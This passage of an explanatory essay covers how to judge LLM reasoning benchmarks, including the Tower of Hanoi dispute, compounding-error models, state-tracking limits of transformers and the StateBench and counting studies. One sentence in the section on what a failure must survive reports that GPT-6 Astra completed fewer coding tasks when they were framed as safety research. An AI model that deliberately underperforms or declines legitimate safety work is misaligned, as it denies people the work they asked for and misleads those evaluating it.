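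The results conflict less than they seem to. With only 96 configurations, a second factor has to be strong to stand out from chance, while a slight improvement in prediction is easier to detect. Three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better than the average did. The scores therefore seem to contain more than one dimension, but that extra information isn't specific to economic work. Testing whether it is would require hiding all four economic benchmarks at once, or comparing the scores with performance in real jobs.

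### What would count as a valid test of reasoning

How serious these findings are depends on what validity requires. Suppose a company wants to use a reasoning benchmark to choose a model to fill in tax forms.

On Cronbach and Meehl's account, the scores must fit a theory of how reasoning relates to other abilities. They fit poorly because reasoning tests correlate no more strongly with each other than with knowledge tests. A high correlation between reasoning and knowledge would not be a problem by itself, since theories of human ability predict one. When scores and theory conflict, Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is much less mature than psychological testing.

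For Messick and Kane, the company needs evidence for its use of the score. It could check whether models with higher scores make fewer mistakes on tax forms, and consider the consequences of the mistakes they do make. If the score predicts well, it matters less whether "reasoning" is the right name. Critics say this approach makes validity depend on so many questions that it is hard to tell when anyone has established it. It also gives little help in deciding what reasoning is, and Kane accepts that abstract abilities usually need a theoretical network as well.

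Borsboom would demand the most, because the company would need evidence that an ability inside the model causes the scores. Researchers might, for instance, alter the relevant components and check whether only the reasoning scores change. Borsboom holds that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that a real cause would produce systematic correlations, so finding the expected pattern is at least a necessary step.

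If an ability is just the behaviour, it cannot cause that behaviour, so a defender of the causal view cannot define it that way to avoid looking inside the model. As Freiesleben points out, doing well on tests about other people's beliefs does not make a model do well on tests of reasoning, even if the same models tend to do well on both.

### Limits that every model shares

Correlations are especially weak evidence about architecture, because they depend entirely on differences between models. If no transformer could solve a certain kind of problem, every transformer would score zero on a benchmark of such problems. The formula for a correlation divides by the spread of the scores, which would also be zero, so the benchmark's correlations would be undefined and researchers would leave it out. A limit that lowered every transformer's score by the same amount would not affect the correlations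 either, because the calculation subtracts the average.

Researchers could notice a shared failure in the raw scores, but they would still have to explain it. For example, 47 of 53 models failed every two-word question in bAbI because of an instruction, not their design.

Hardy and colleagues estimated that about 4% of the variation in leaderboard scores was associated with architecture, compared with 9% for who submitted the model and 43% for the benchmark used. Practically all current language models are transformers, so the architecture categories mostly distinguish variants of one design, and the low figure doesn't show that architecture matters little. The figure for submitters combines differences in data, tuning and record-keeping.

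Adding models of a different design would help only if the test measured the same thing in both groups. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) defines it as two test-takers with the same level of the ability having the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Without it, a new architecture's lower score might mean less ability, or only that the answer format is harder for its models. Checking for invariance requires scores from many models of each design, and leaderboards include few models that are not transformers.

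## Tower of Hanoi: when a failure looks like a limit of the model

Correlations between benchmarks cannot reveal a limit that every model shares, but researchers can look for one by making a problem steadily harder and watching where scores fall. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, some of whom had also worked on GSM-Symbolic, did this with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025). Leading reasoning models solved small versions of each puzzle but almost none of the large ones. Some critics of language models took this as proof that the models cannot reason, while defenders blamed the experiment.

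### Four puzzles of adjustable size

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. To free the largest of *n* disks, the player has to move the other *n* − 1 to the spare peg, and later has to move them all again to put them back on top. The smallest possible number of moves, *M*(*n*), is therefore

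*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1, with *M*(1) = 1,

which works out as 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1. Seven disks need 127 moves and ten need 1,023. The method is the same for any number of disks, so a larger puzzle takes longer but requires no new idea.

In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue pieces swap sides on a single row, which takes (*n* + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. Blocks World requires rearranging stacks of blocks into a given order.

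Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini. They collected 25 answers for each puzzle size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per answer. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list and marked the whole answer wrong if any move was illegal.

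On the easiest puzzles, the models without written reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better at medium sizes, and both kinds scored about zero at large sizes. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. The number of moves alone did not determine difficulty, since Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11.

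Two further results seemed to show that the failures had a deeper cause than the length of the answers. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even with most of their budget unused. Giving them an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

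### Room for the answer

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came out the same month and argued that the collapse was mainly due to the design of the experiment. Lawsen credits an AI model, Claude Opus, with most of the writing.

One of Lawsen's objections was that long solutions might not fit in the token budget. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so the full list of moves needs about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13. A model limited to 64,000 tokens cannot write out the 13-disk list, however well it reasons. Apple has since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the models were already failing at eight disks, where the full list needs only about 2,550 tokens.

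Lawsen's first version put the limit at six or seven disks, which would have explained the collapse. It assumed that a model rewrites the complete list of moves at every step of its reasoning. After commenters pointed out that models do not do this, Lawsen corrected the calculation and acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the limit.

Later experiments also count against this objection. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models had 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi, and no answer was cut off. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more disks.

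Lawsen's revised argument is that models stop early by choice. In one replication, a model ended its list of moves with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". The scoring program would count this as a failure, although the model may have been able to continue. Stopping early could also explain why the models wrote less on large puzzles, but it cannot explain wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen does not report how often models stopped early.

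### Puzzles without a solution

Lawsen also noticed that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles were impossible. With a boat that holds three people, at most five pairs can cross, but Apple had tested larger groups and counted every answer as a failure. This objection was correct, and the revised paper covers only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues reply that most of the models' scores had already collapsed at three pairs, so the impossible puzzles did not cause the collapse.

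Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test using only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. The solution repeats a simple pattern for 197 crossings, in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. Gemini did much worse with five pairs and a boat for three, a puzzle with a far shorter solution but few safe moves. It had little trouble with a boat for two, the size Apple had used for three pairs, so not every reasoning model shows the early collapse.

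Their paper also contains a mistake. To explain why the puzzle with five pairs is so hard, they compare it with puzzles that have more pairs and the same three-person boat. They describe those larger puzzles as having more solutions, but the puzzles have none under the rule they give in the paper.

A smaller objection concerns Blocks World. Lawsen quotes a prompt that asks for the shortest solution. Finding it is much harder than finding a solution that works, but the scoring program accepted both. Models that followed the instruction may have spent effort on a requirement that did not affect the score.

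### A program instead of a list

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens, whereas listing the 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000. Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate, but the result makes it unlikely that the models failed because they did not know the method.

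Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are well known and probably appear in the training data. They compare asking for a program to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand, where the teacher already has the answer and wants to see the working. The reply is fair if the test is meant to measure whether a model can carry out a long procedure itself. But it does not show whether the failures come from poor reasoning or from occasional slips in a procedure the model understands.

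### How small errors compound

A sharp collapse can come from a small, constant error rate. If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the answer, its chance of a perfect solution is

*P* = *p*<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1</sup>.

The table gives this chance for three levels of accuracy per move.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
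|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 98.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 0 | about 0 | 4% |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of success. Squaring barely changes a number close to 1 but quickly shrinks a smaller one. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of solving the whole puzzle is 88% with seven disks, 77% with eight, 60% with nine, 36% with ten, 13% with eleven and 2% with twelve. On a graph of success rate against number of disks, it looks as if the model suddenly stops reasoning, although its accuracy on each move has not changed.

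The formula plausibly explains one of Apple's results. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks, which would require 99.3% accuracy per move. At that accuracy, it would solve about 3% of attempts at nine disks, where Apple reports a collapse. Compounding error would also explain why supplying the Tower of Hanoi algorithm did not help, since a model that has already learned the method can still make errors while following it. The algorithm Apple supplied for Checker Jumping was a trial-and-error search, so it did not reduce the task to following fixed steps.

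*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) treats an abrupt fall as a sign that models rely on rules of thumb, and says real step-by-step reasoning would decline gradually. But the paper also gives the same compounding formula and notes that it leads to a sharp collapse, so an abrupt fall cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

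### What the simple formula assumes

The formula assumes that every move is equally likely to go wrong, that one mistake does not affect the chance of another, and that the model never corrects itself. Some of Apple's data do not fit the first assumption. Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake should come equally early in both puzzles.

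Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out one source of random error by having DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable next token. The collapse remained and came slightly earlier, which shows that random choice of tokens is not the main cause. But a model can still make mistakes when it always picks the most probable token, and those mistakes compound in the same way.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumptions with a task that requires no planning. The model receives a list of words with a number for each. At every turn it gets one of the words and must add that word's number to a running total. The largest Qwen3 model in this experiment was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns.

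The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong answers. The models made more new errors when the record contained more wrong answers, so their mistakes were not independent. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not.

They also measured how many additions a model could do in one answer while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. By the simple formula, GPT-5 would need about 99.99% accuracy per step to reach its length, and Gemini about 99.8%. A difference in accuracy that would hardly show on an ordinary benchmark can therefore mean an 18-fold difference in the length of task a model can finish. But a sum is easier to split into parts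 than the Tower of Hanoi, so these lengths can't be converted directly into a number of disks.

### Errors that build up inside one answer

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that independent errors fit their data poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies in the attention layers build up over a long text, and that the model writes a wrong token when the total crosses a threshold. If the typical size of the total grows in proportion to the task's length *c*, the chance of a correct answer is

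*a* = P(χ<sup>2</sup><sub>*q*</sub> < *q*/(*rc*<sup>2</sup>)).

Here *r* measures the noise, *q* is roughly the number of ways an answer can go wrong, and χ<sup>2</sup><sub>*q*</sub> is the sum of the squares of *q* standard normal random numbers. For *q* = 2, the formula reduces to *a* = 1 − e<sup>−1/(*rc*<sup>2</sup>)</sup>. If a model with this kind of error gets 90% of 100-step tasks right, it should get almost all 50-step tasks right but only 44% of 200-step tasks. With independent errors, the figures would be 95% and 81%. When noise builds up, scores therefore stay near perfect up to a greater task length and then fall more steeply than they would with independent errors.

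Raju and Netrapalli tested this on eight tasks with two Gemini models and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they labelled ten disks in random order so that a memorised solution would not work. They also gave the models a simple rule for finding which disk to move at each step. Accuracy still collapsed as they asked for more moves, and the accuracy curve fitted their formula.

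The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, and the formula fitted once they made the model follow a single method. The good fit shows that accuracy can collapse steeply without a sudden change in how a model reasons. It does not prove that attention is the cause, because they inferred the noise from the answers and did not measure it inside the models.

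### A million moves without an error

If small errors cause the collapse, catching them early should prevent it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this on the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering.

Their system asked for one move at a time. Each request contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, but none of the earlier text. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position. The system collected several replies to each request and accepted an answer once it had appeared three more times than any other. It discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were more likely to contain mistakes.

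With two competing answers and a required lead of *k* votes, the right answer wins with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

If each reply is right 99.9% of the time, a three-vote lead reduces the error rate to about one in a billion. The chance of any error in the whole puzzle is then about 0.1%, whereas without voting an error would be practically certain. This assumes that errors are independent, which was not always true. One move took 18 rounds of voting. The system still made every move correctly.

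Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues had also measured the models' accuracy on single moves. This accuracy hardly changed as the number of disks increased. The collapse must therefore come from doing many moves in a row, at least for these models and with the strategy supplied.

The result refutes the idea that a system built on a language model must fail after a few hundred steps. It does not show that GPT-4.1 mini could solve the puzzle alone, because people supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and the harness kept track of the position and counted the votes.

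### Long tasks in 2026

Newer models still do worse on longer tasks. In April 2026, Utsho and colleagues reported testing six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but often fell by more than half beyond a certain size.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports a more favourable result. A model worked through MD5, a standard calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint, in a chain of 196 tool calls that depended on one another. The system used repeated attempts to make the arithmetic reliable. A run of that length would succeed only 14% of the time at 99% accuracy per step, and 82% of the time at 99.9%. The result suggests the steps had become very reliable, but errors could still compound over a longer chain.

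The most recent models show a similar decline on another kind of task. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D worlds in which one event has to set off the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. The score fell much less when the model ran in OpenAI's Codex harness. These results do not show how many Tower of Hanoi disks the newest models could handle.

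### What a failure must survive

A failure is evidence of a limit of the model only if simpler explanations have been ruled out. The puzzle must have a solution, the answer must fit within the token budget, and the scoring must distinguish a wrong move from an unfinished list of moves. A model can also score low because it is unwilling to do the task, as OpenAI reported in November 2026 after GPT-6 Astra completed fewer coding tasks when they were framed as safety research.

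For a long task, researchers should also measure accuracy on single steps and use it to calculate how often the model should complete the whole task. If the model fails about as often as predicted, the failure provides no evidence beyond the single-step error rate. If it fails much more often, researchers can test whether the steps get harder, whether earlier mistakes cause new ones, or whether the model has changed its method. They can then try to remove the failure with more training, written reasoning or voting.

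Even a failure that remains after all these checks is evidence only about the models tested. Apple's researchers could not examine the internals of the closed models, and they did not compare architectures. Extending their result to every transformer would require an argument about the architecture itself.

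## State tracking: a limit known by proof and a test built to find it

State tracking means working out the current state of something after a sequence of changes to it. A computer does this when it updates the variables in a program, and so does a reader who remembers which room each character in a story is in. Theorists have argued that, under certain conditions, no transformer can track state over sequences of every length, whatever its weights.

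### Eight swaps

A small puzzle shows the difficulty of state tracking. Five variables, *a* to *e*, start with the values 1 to 5, and each swap exchanges the values of two of them. The solver must say what *e* holds after eight swaps.

| Swap | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1. *a* and *c* | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2. *b* and *e* | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
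| 3. *c* and *d* | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 4. *a* and *b* | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5. *d* and *e* | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 6. *b* and *c* | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 7. *a* and *e* | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 8. *c* and *e* | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The answer is 3. That value started in *c*, moved to *a*, then to *b*, then back to *c*, and reached *e* only in the last swap. Swaps that don't involve *e* can still change the answer. Without the first swap, *e* would end up holding 1.

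A person would go through the swaps in order, which takes eight steps. A machine that can do many things at once can finish faster, because any two consecutive swaps amount to a single rearrangement of the five variables. It can combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at the same time. Eight swaps become four rearrangements, then two, then one, which takes three rounds. Each doubling of the sequence adds one round, so 1,024 swaps take ten.

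A transformer resembles this machine in that each layer processes all positions at once and the layers run one after another. The number of layers is fixed, so if each round took one layer, a ten-layer network could follow 1,024 swaps but not 2,048. A network with more layers could follow more swaps, but it would still have a limit.

This argument fails if the task has a shortcut that avoids the rounds, as some tasks do. For example, if every update added 1 or 3 to the same variable, the order would not matter, and a network could count the updates of each kind. The hard part is to show that swaps of five variables have no such shortcut.

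### Two classes of circuit

Theorists study this question using circuits, which are networks of logic gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) that circuits model transformers well because both compute in parallel stages. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output.

TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> are classes of problems that circuits can solve with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input's length. In TC<sup>0</sup>, the circuit's depth stays fixed however long the input is. Each gate may read any number of inputs, and some gates take a majority vote, which allows the circuit to count. In NC<sup>1</sup>, each gate reads at most two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as the number of rounds does in the shell game.

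Everything in TC<sup>0</sup> is also in NC<sup>1</sup>. Theorists generally believe that NC<sup>1</sup> is larger, but this is unproved. A theorem that David Barrington published in 1989 implies that any problem in NC<sup>1</sup> can be written as a sequence of rearrangements of five items, as in the shell game. A fixed-depth circuit that solved the five-item game at every length could therefore solve everything in NC<sup>1</sup>, and the two classes would be equal. For four items or fewer, such a circuit does exist.

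In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that TC<sup>0</sup> circuits can reproduce a transformer's forward pass. So if TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> differ, no transformer can solve the five-variable shell game at every length in one pass.

### What the proof assumes

The result applies only to a model that answers at once or after a fixed number of passes. It also assumes limited numerical precision, meaning that the number of bits in each of the network's numbers may grow only with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the input adds a constant number of bits. Deployed models normally use a fixed number of bits, which gives them no more computational power than this assumption allows.

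The theorem applies when the number of layers stays fixed while the input grows without bound. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that real models have a maximum input length, such as 256,000 tokens. The theorem doesn't give the length at which a particular transformer fails, and it leaves open whether a large enough one could handle every sequence up to its maximum input length.

The remaining condition is the unproved assumption that TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> differ. Proofs that no efficient method exists for a problem have been hard to find, though AI has recently produced some. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes two from November 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture P ≠ NP, and OpenAI proved a lower limit on the number of steps needed to multiply matrices. Neither result settles whether TC<sup>0</sup>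 equals NC<sup>1</sup>.

### Writing the steps down

A chain of thought removes this obstacle by letting the model write the values of all five variables after each swap, as in the table above. Each new line then depends only on the previous line and one swap, which a single pass can handle. The number of passes now grows with the input, so the theorem no longer applies.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small transformers trained from scratch. The models received sequences of up to 128 rearrangements of five items and had to name the overall result. Each rearrangement came from a set of 60, so a guess would be right 1.67% of the time. Models that wrote down the running result after every step were always right. When the researchers replaced this text with meaningless filler of similar length, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%, close to the rate for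 guessing. Filler gives a network more positions to process in parallel, but no more sequential steps.

Models trained to answer without a chain succeeded only on short sequences. A two-layer network could follow about 8 rearrangements, a four-layer network about 30, and an eight-layer network about 110. The researchers showed these models the correct running result at every position during training, so a lack of feedback does not explain the limit.

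Two comparison tasks also had 60 possible results, but both have a fixed-depth shortcut. On the easier one, where order does not matter, the models without a chain were always right at 128 steps. They scored 25% on the other because of their training, which had given them only part of the shortcut. On the five-item task they scored no better than chance, as the theory predicts for long sequences.

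The drawback of a chain is its length. Restating five values after each of 64,000 swaps would take 320,000 numbers, and noting only the two values that changed would still take 128,000. Each written step can also introduce an error, and errors compound as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. Models that He and colleagues trained to write only every second result, or fewer, did no better than guessing. This probably reflects a difficulty in training, because the theorem does not require a written step for each update when a single pass can combine several.

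Other methods work on the same principle. A network can run its layers in a loop, but for the hardest tasks this helps only if the number of loops grows with the length of the input. A code tool takes much less computation, because the model writes a few lines of code once and the program can then apply 64,000 swaps almost instantly. Getting the data into the program is easy if the harness supplies it as a file, but may be unreliable if the model has to copy it out.

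Larger models are much less reliable at writing the steps than the small ones trained for the task. He et al. described the five-item task to open Qwen3 models in words, as a series of rotations of an object. With a full chain of thought, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. Without a chain, no Qwen3 model scored above 3% at any length, even on the comparison tasks that have shortcuts. The theorem cannot explain a failure after four rotations, because a two-layer network that has learned the rules in training can track that many in one pass. Qwen3 had to read the rules in its prompt, which may have been harder than tracking the rotations.

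### StateBench

Swaps are only one kind of state tracking, and everyday tasks often involve simpler kinds. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduced StateBench, a benchmark with four levels of difficulty. The levels come from Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes's 1965 theorem that a few kinds of simple component are enough to build any system with finitely many states, much as primes are enough to build whole numbers. Each level allows more kinds of component than the one before.

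| Level | Technical name | Line of code | What the solver must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write once | r-trivial | `let x = 4` | Find the line that sets *x* |
| Overwrite | aperiodic | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | Find the last line that sets *x* |
| Self-update | soluble | `x = x + 5` | Combine all changes since *x* was last set |
| Swap | general finite | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | Follow values from one variable to another |

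The researchers began with sequences that mix swaps with new values, and derived the three easier versions by replacing the swaps. The four versions of a problem therefore have the same number of variables and updates in the same places. The sequences contain 8 to 64,000 updates and come in six formats, including computer code, spreadsheet instructions and people moving between rooms. Each sequence has one correct and four incorrect final states, so a model choosing among them would score 20% by guessing.

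The theoretical limits of transformers depend on details of their design. If TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> differ, an idealised transformer, whose attention averages over the best-matching positions and whose precision grows with the input, can solve the first three levels in one pass but none above them. For real models, which use softmax attention, the third level is an upper limit, and nobody knows whether they reach it. With fixed precision, they may manage only the first level and perhaps part of the second.

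StateBench's top level also includes sequences with two or four variables, which are easier in theory because swaps reach the hardest class only with five or more. The theorem about TC<sup>0</sup> would not explain a failure on those sequences.

### How a recurrent network can swap

A recurrent network reads its input in order and updates an internal memory at each token, so its number of sequential steps grows with the input even when it writes nothing. The recurrent design in StateBench is called Gated DeltaNet. Its memory is a table of numbers, *S*, and at token *t* it computes

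*S<sub>t</sub>* = *α*(*I* − *βkk*<sup>T</sup>)*S*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *βkv*<sup>T</sup>.

*k* determines which part of the memory to change, *v* is the new content, *β* is the strength of the change, and *α* controls how much of the old memory remains. *I* is the identity matrix, and multiplying by it leaves the memory unchanged. If *α* and *β* are both 1 and *k* selects one row, the update erases that row and writes *v* in its place, which is all that the assignment `x = 4` requires.

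A swap needs a larger *β*. If the memory has two rows, and *k* = (1, −1)/√2, *v* = 0 and *β* = 2, the matrix *I* − 2*kk*<sup>T</sup> has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so multiplying the memory by it swaps the memory's rows. In the ordinary version of Gated DeltaNet, *β* cannot exceed 1. An extended version allows values up to 2, and earlier work proved that this version can solve all four levels at any length, even with a fixed number of bits.

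The ordinary version can solve every overwriting problem. With rounded arithmetic, which computers use, it can also determine whether a sequence of identical symbols has odd or even length, a simple self-updating task. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives an example in which each symbol triggers the same multiplication. With rounding to two decimal places, the memory alternates between (0.12, 0.15) and (0.11, 0.16), so it records whether the count is odd or even. An earlier theorem correctly showed that the same design cannot do this task with exact arithmetic, but that limit does not apply on a computer that rounds.

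### Models trained on the task

The researchers compared transformers, both versions of Gated DeltaNet, and hybrids that combine Gated DeltaNet layers with attention layers. They trained models with 275 million weights from scratch on StateBench sequences of 8 to 256 updates, then tested them on sequences of up to 64,000. Such a matched comparison is rarely possible with leading systems.

On the first three levels, Gated DeltaNet was essentially perfect at every length, and the hybrids were close. The transformers learned write-once and overwriting problems well at the lengths they had trained on, but did worse on longer ones. Transformers with rotary position embedding, a common way of representing word order, continued to do well up to about ten times the training length, while those without any position information got worse as soon as problems exceeded it.

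On swaps, the transformers did not fully learn even sequences of the lengths used in training, but both versions of Gated DeltaNet did. On longer sequences, the ordinary version got worse immediately, while the extended version kept working up to about ten times the training length. The hybrids showed the same difference.

The ranking on swaps is what we would expect from the theory, but several of the failures are not. Some setting of the extended version's weights would solve swaps at any length, but training did not find it. Transformers can also represent a general solution to write-once problems, yet these transformers failed on long ones. The experiment is therefore evidence of a real difference between the designs, but it does not show that each failure is due to an architectural limit.

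### Models trained on ordinary text

Models trained on general text did much worse than the theory allows. The researchers tested two open models with 7 billion weights each. Olmo 3 is a transformer, and Olmo Hybrid combines attention with the extended version of Gated DeltaNet. They used each model's best result across the six formats. Both models did well on write-once problems and reached about 90% on overwriting, with lower scores on long inputs. On swaps, both scored at chance at every length.

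Olmo Hybrid's architecture can express the hardest level, and a much smaller model of the same kind learned it when trained on it directly, so Olmo Hybrid's failure cannot be a limit of the architecture. Training on ordinary text probably does little to teach a general method for swaps. The models also did far better when a sequence resembled an existing test of memory for long texts than when the same sequence described changes to spreadsheet cells.

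The frontier models in the study were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They had to write out the final state instead of choosing from five options. All four did well on write-once and overwriting problems. On self-updates and swaps, their accuracy fell as the input got longer and reached chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* does not report the reasoning effort, output limit or tool access for these runs in its main text or appendix. All three affect what the failures mean. If the models had to answer immediately, the theorem may apply to their failures on swaps. If they could reason but had a small token budget, they may have run out of tokens. An input of 10,000 to 64,000 tokens contains very roughly 400 to 4,000 updates, and reasoning through 4,000 updates at ten tokens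 each would take 40,000 tokens. With a working code tool, all four levels should have been easy, so the low scores suggest that the models had no such tool, did not use it or copied the data incorrectly.

### Counting identical letters

Counting is simpler than following swaps because the order of the items does not matter. An idealised transformer can count items using attention in a single layer, but deployed models fail at it on short inputs.

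Dai and Fan tested 126 model variants in May 2026 for *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, a paper hosted by Stanford University. The revised version, *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (2026), extended the study to 205 models. The prompt contained a string such as "a, a, a, a", and the model had to return the exact number of letters without tools. Dai and Fan defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it was right more often than wrong.

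The models' median counting capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627. Accuracy stayed close to 100% and then collapsed over a narrow range of lengths. Some wrong answers were off by exactly 100, and others were round numbers. Median capacity rose 1.6-fold between the earliest and latest release years, while the amount of text models could accept rose about 80-fold. Claude Sonnet 5 could count to 89 when commas separated the letters but only to 19 when section signs (§) did, so it was not using a counting method that worked equally well on any symbols.

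Written reasoning did not help on the whole. In 77 models that could run with or without it, the median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan suggest that a written note is useful only if the model can connect it to a place in the input. After writing "40 so far", a model has to find the forty-first letter, but all the letters look the same. In two models, even copying the string into a tool failed after a few hundred items, so a code tool would not reliably help unless it received the string directly.

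Reasoning did help on a task in which four objects trade places. It improved 12 of 13 models, and the median improvement was 4.6-fold. Each swap names the objects involved, so a model can connect its written reasoning to the input. Without reasoning, the models also failed on long sequences of swaps, even though four objects are few enough for a fixed-depth shortcut to exist.

The first version of the study concluded that "all models lack open-ended logical generalization". The revised version is more cautious and notes that no theorem predicts or forbids counting at any length in the models people use, which differ from the idealised ones in training, precision and design. The experiment showed a consistent weakness across many models but did not identify its cause.

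### Why the frontier failures do not settle the cause

The theory identified a task on which transformers should fail and explained why more training would not be enough. Researchers could then build a test around that task, with easier versions for comparison. Testing trained models revealed what the theory could not, including the lengths at which they fail and that many of them fail on problems their design can solve.

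The frontier models' results do not closely match the TC<sup>0</sup> argument, which puts the boundary for idealised transformers between self-updates and swaps. The models failed on both. Theorems for lower precision put the boundary earlier, which fits better. But all these theorems concern answers without a chain of thought, and the frontier models are reasoning models. It is also uncertain which theorem would apply, because the models' designs are not fully public.

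Accumulated errors could produce the same pattern. In overwriting problems, a mistake about an early value usually does no harm because a later line replaces it. On StateBench's two easier levels, changing a variable could alter the final state at only 8% of steps in the typical sequence, compared with about 75% on the two harder levels. If every update had to be correct, even a model with 99.9% accuracy per update would correctly complete 67% of sequences with 400 updates and 2% of those with 4,000.

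Rerunning the frontier models with larger, stated reasoning budgets would help show whether the test setup caused part of the failure.

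## Planetary orbits and long multiplication: looking past the correct answer

The cause of the frontier models' failures on StateBench is still unknown. But researchers can retrain and inspect small networks that learn a subject whose rules are fully known, to check whether a network that answers correctly has learned those rules or something else that gives the same answers.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, chose planetary motion. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravitation, which says that the force between two bodies is

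*F* = *Gm*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sup>2</sup>,

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses, *r* is the distance and *G* is a constant. This law also applies to many problems that have nothing to do with orbits.

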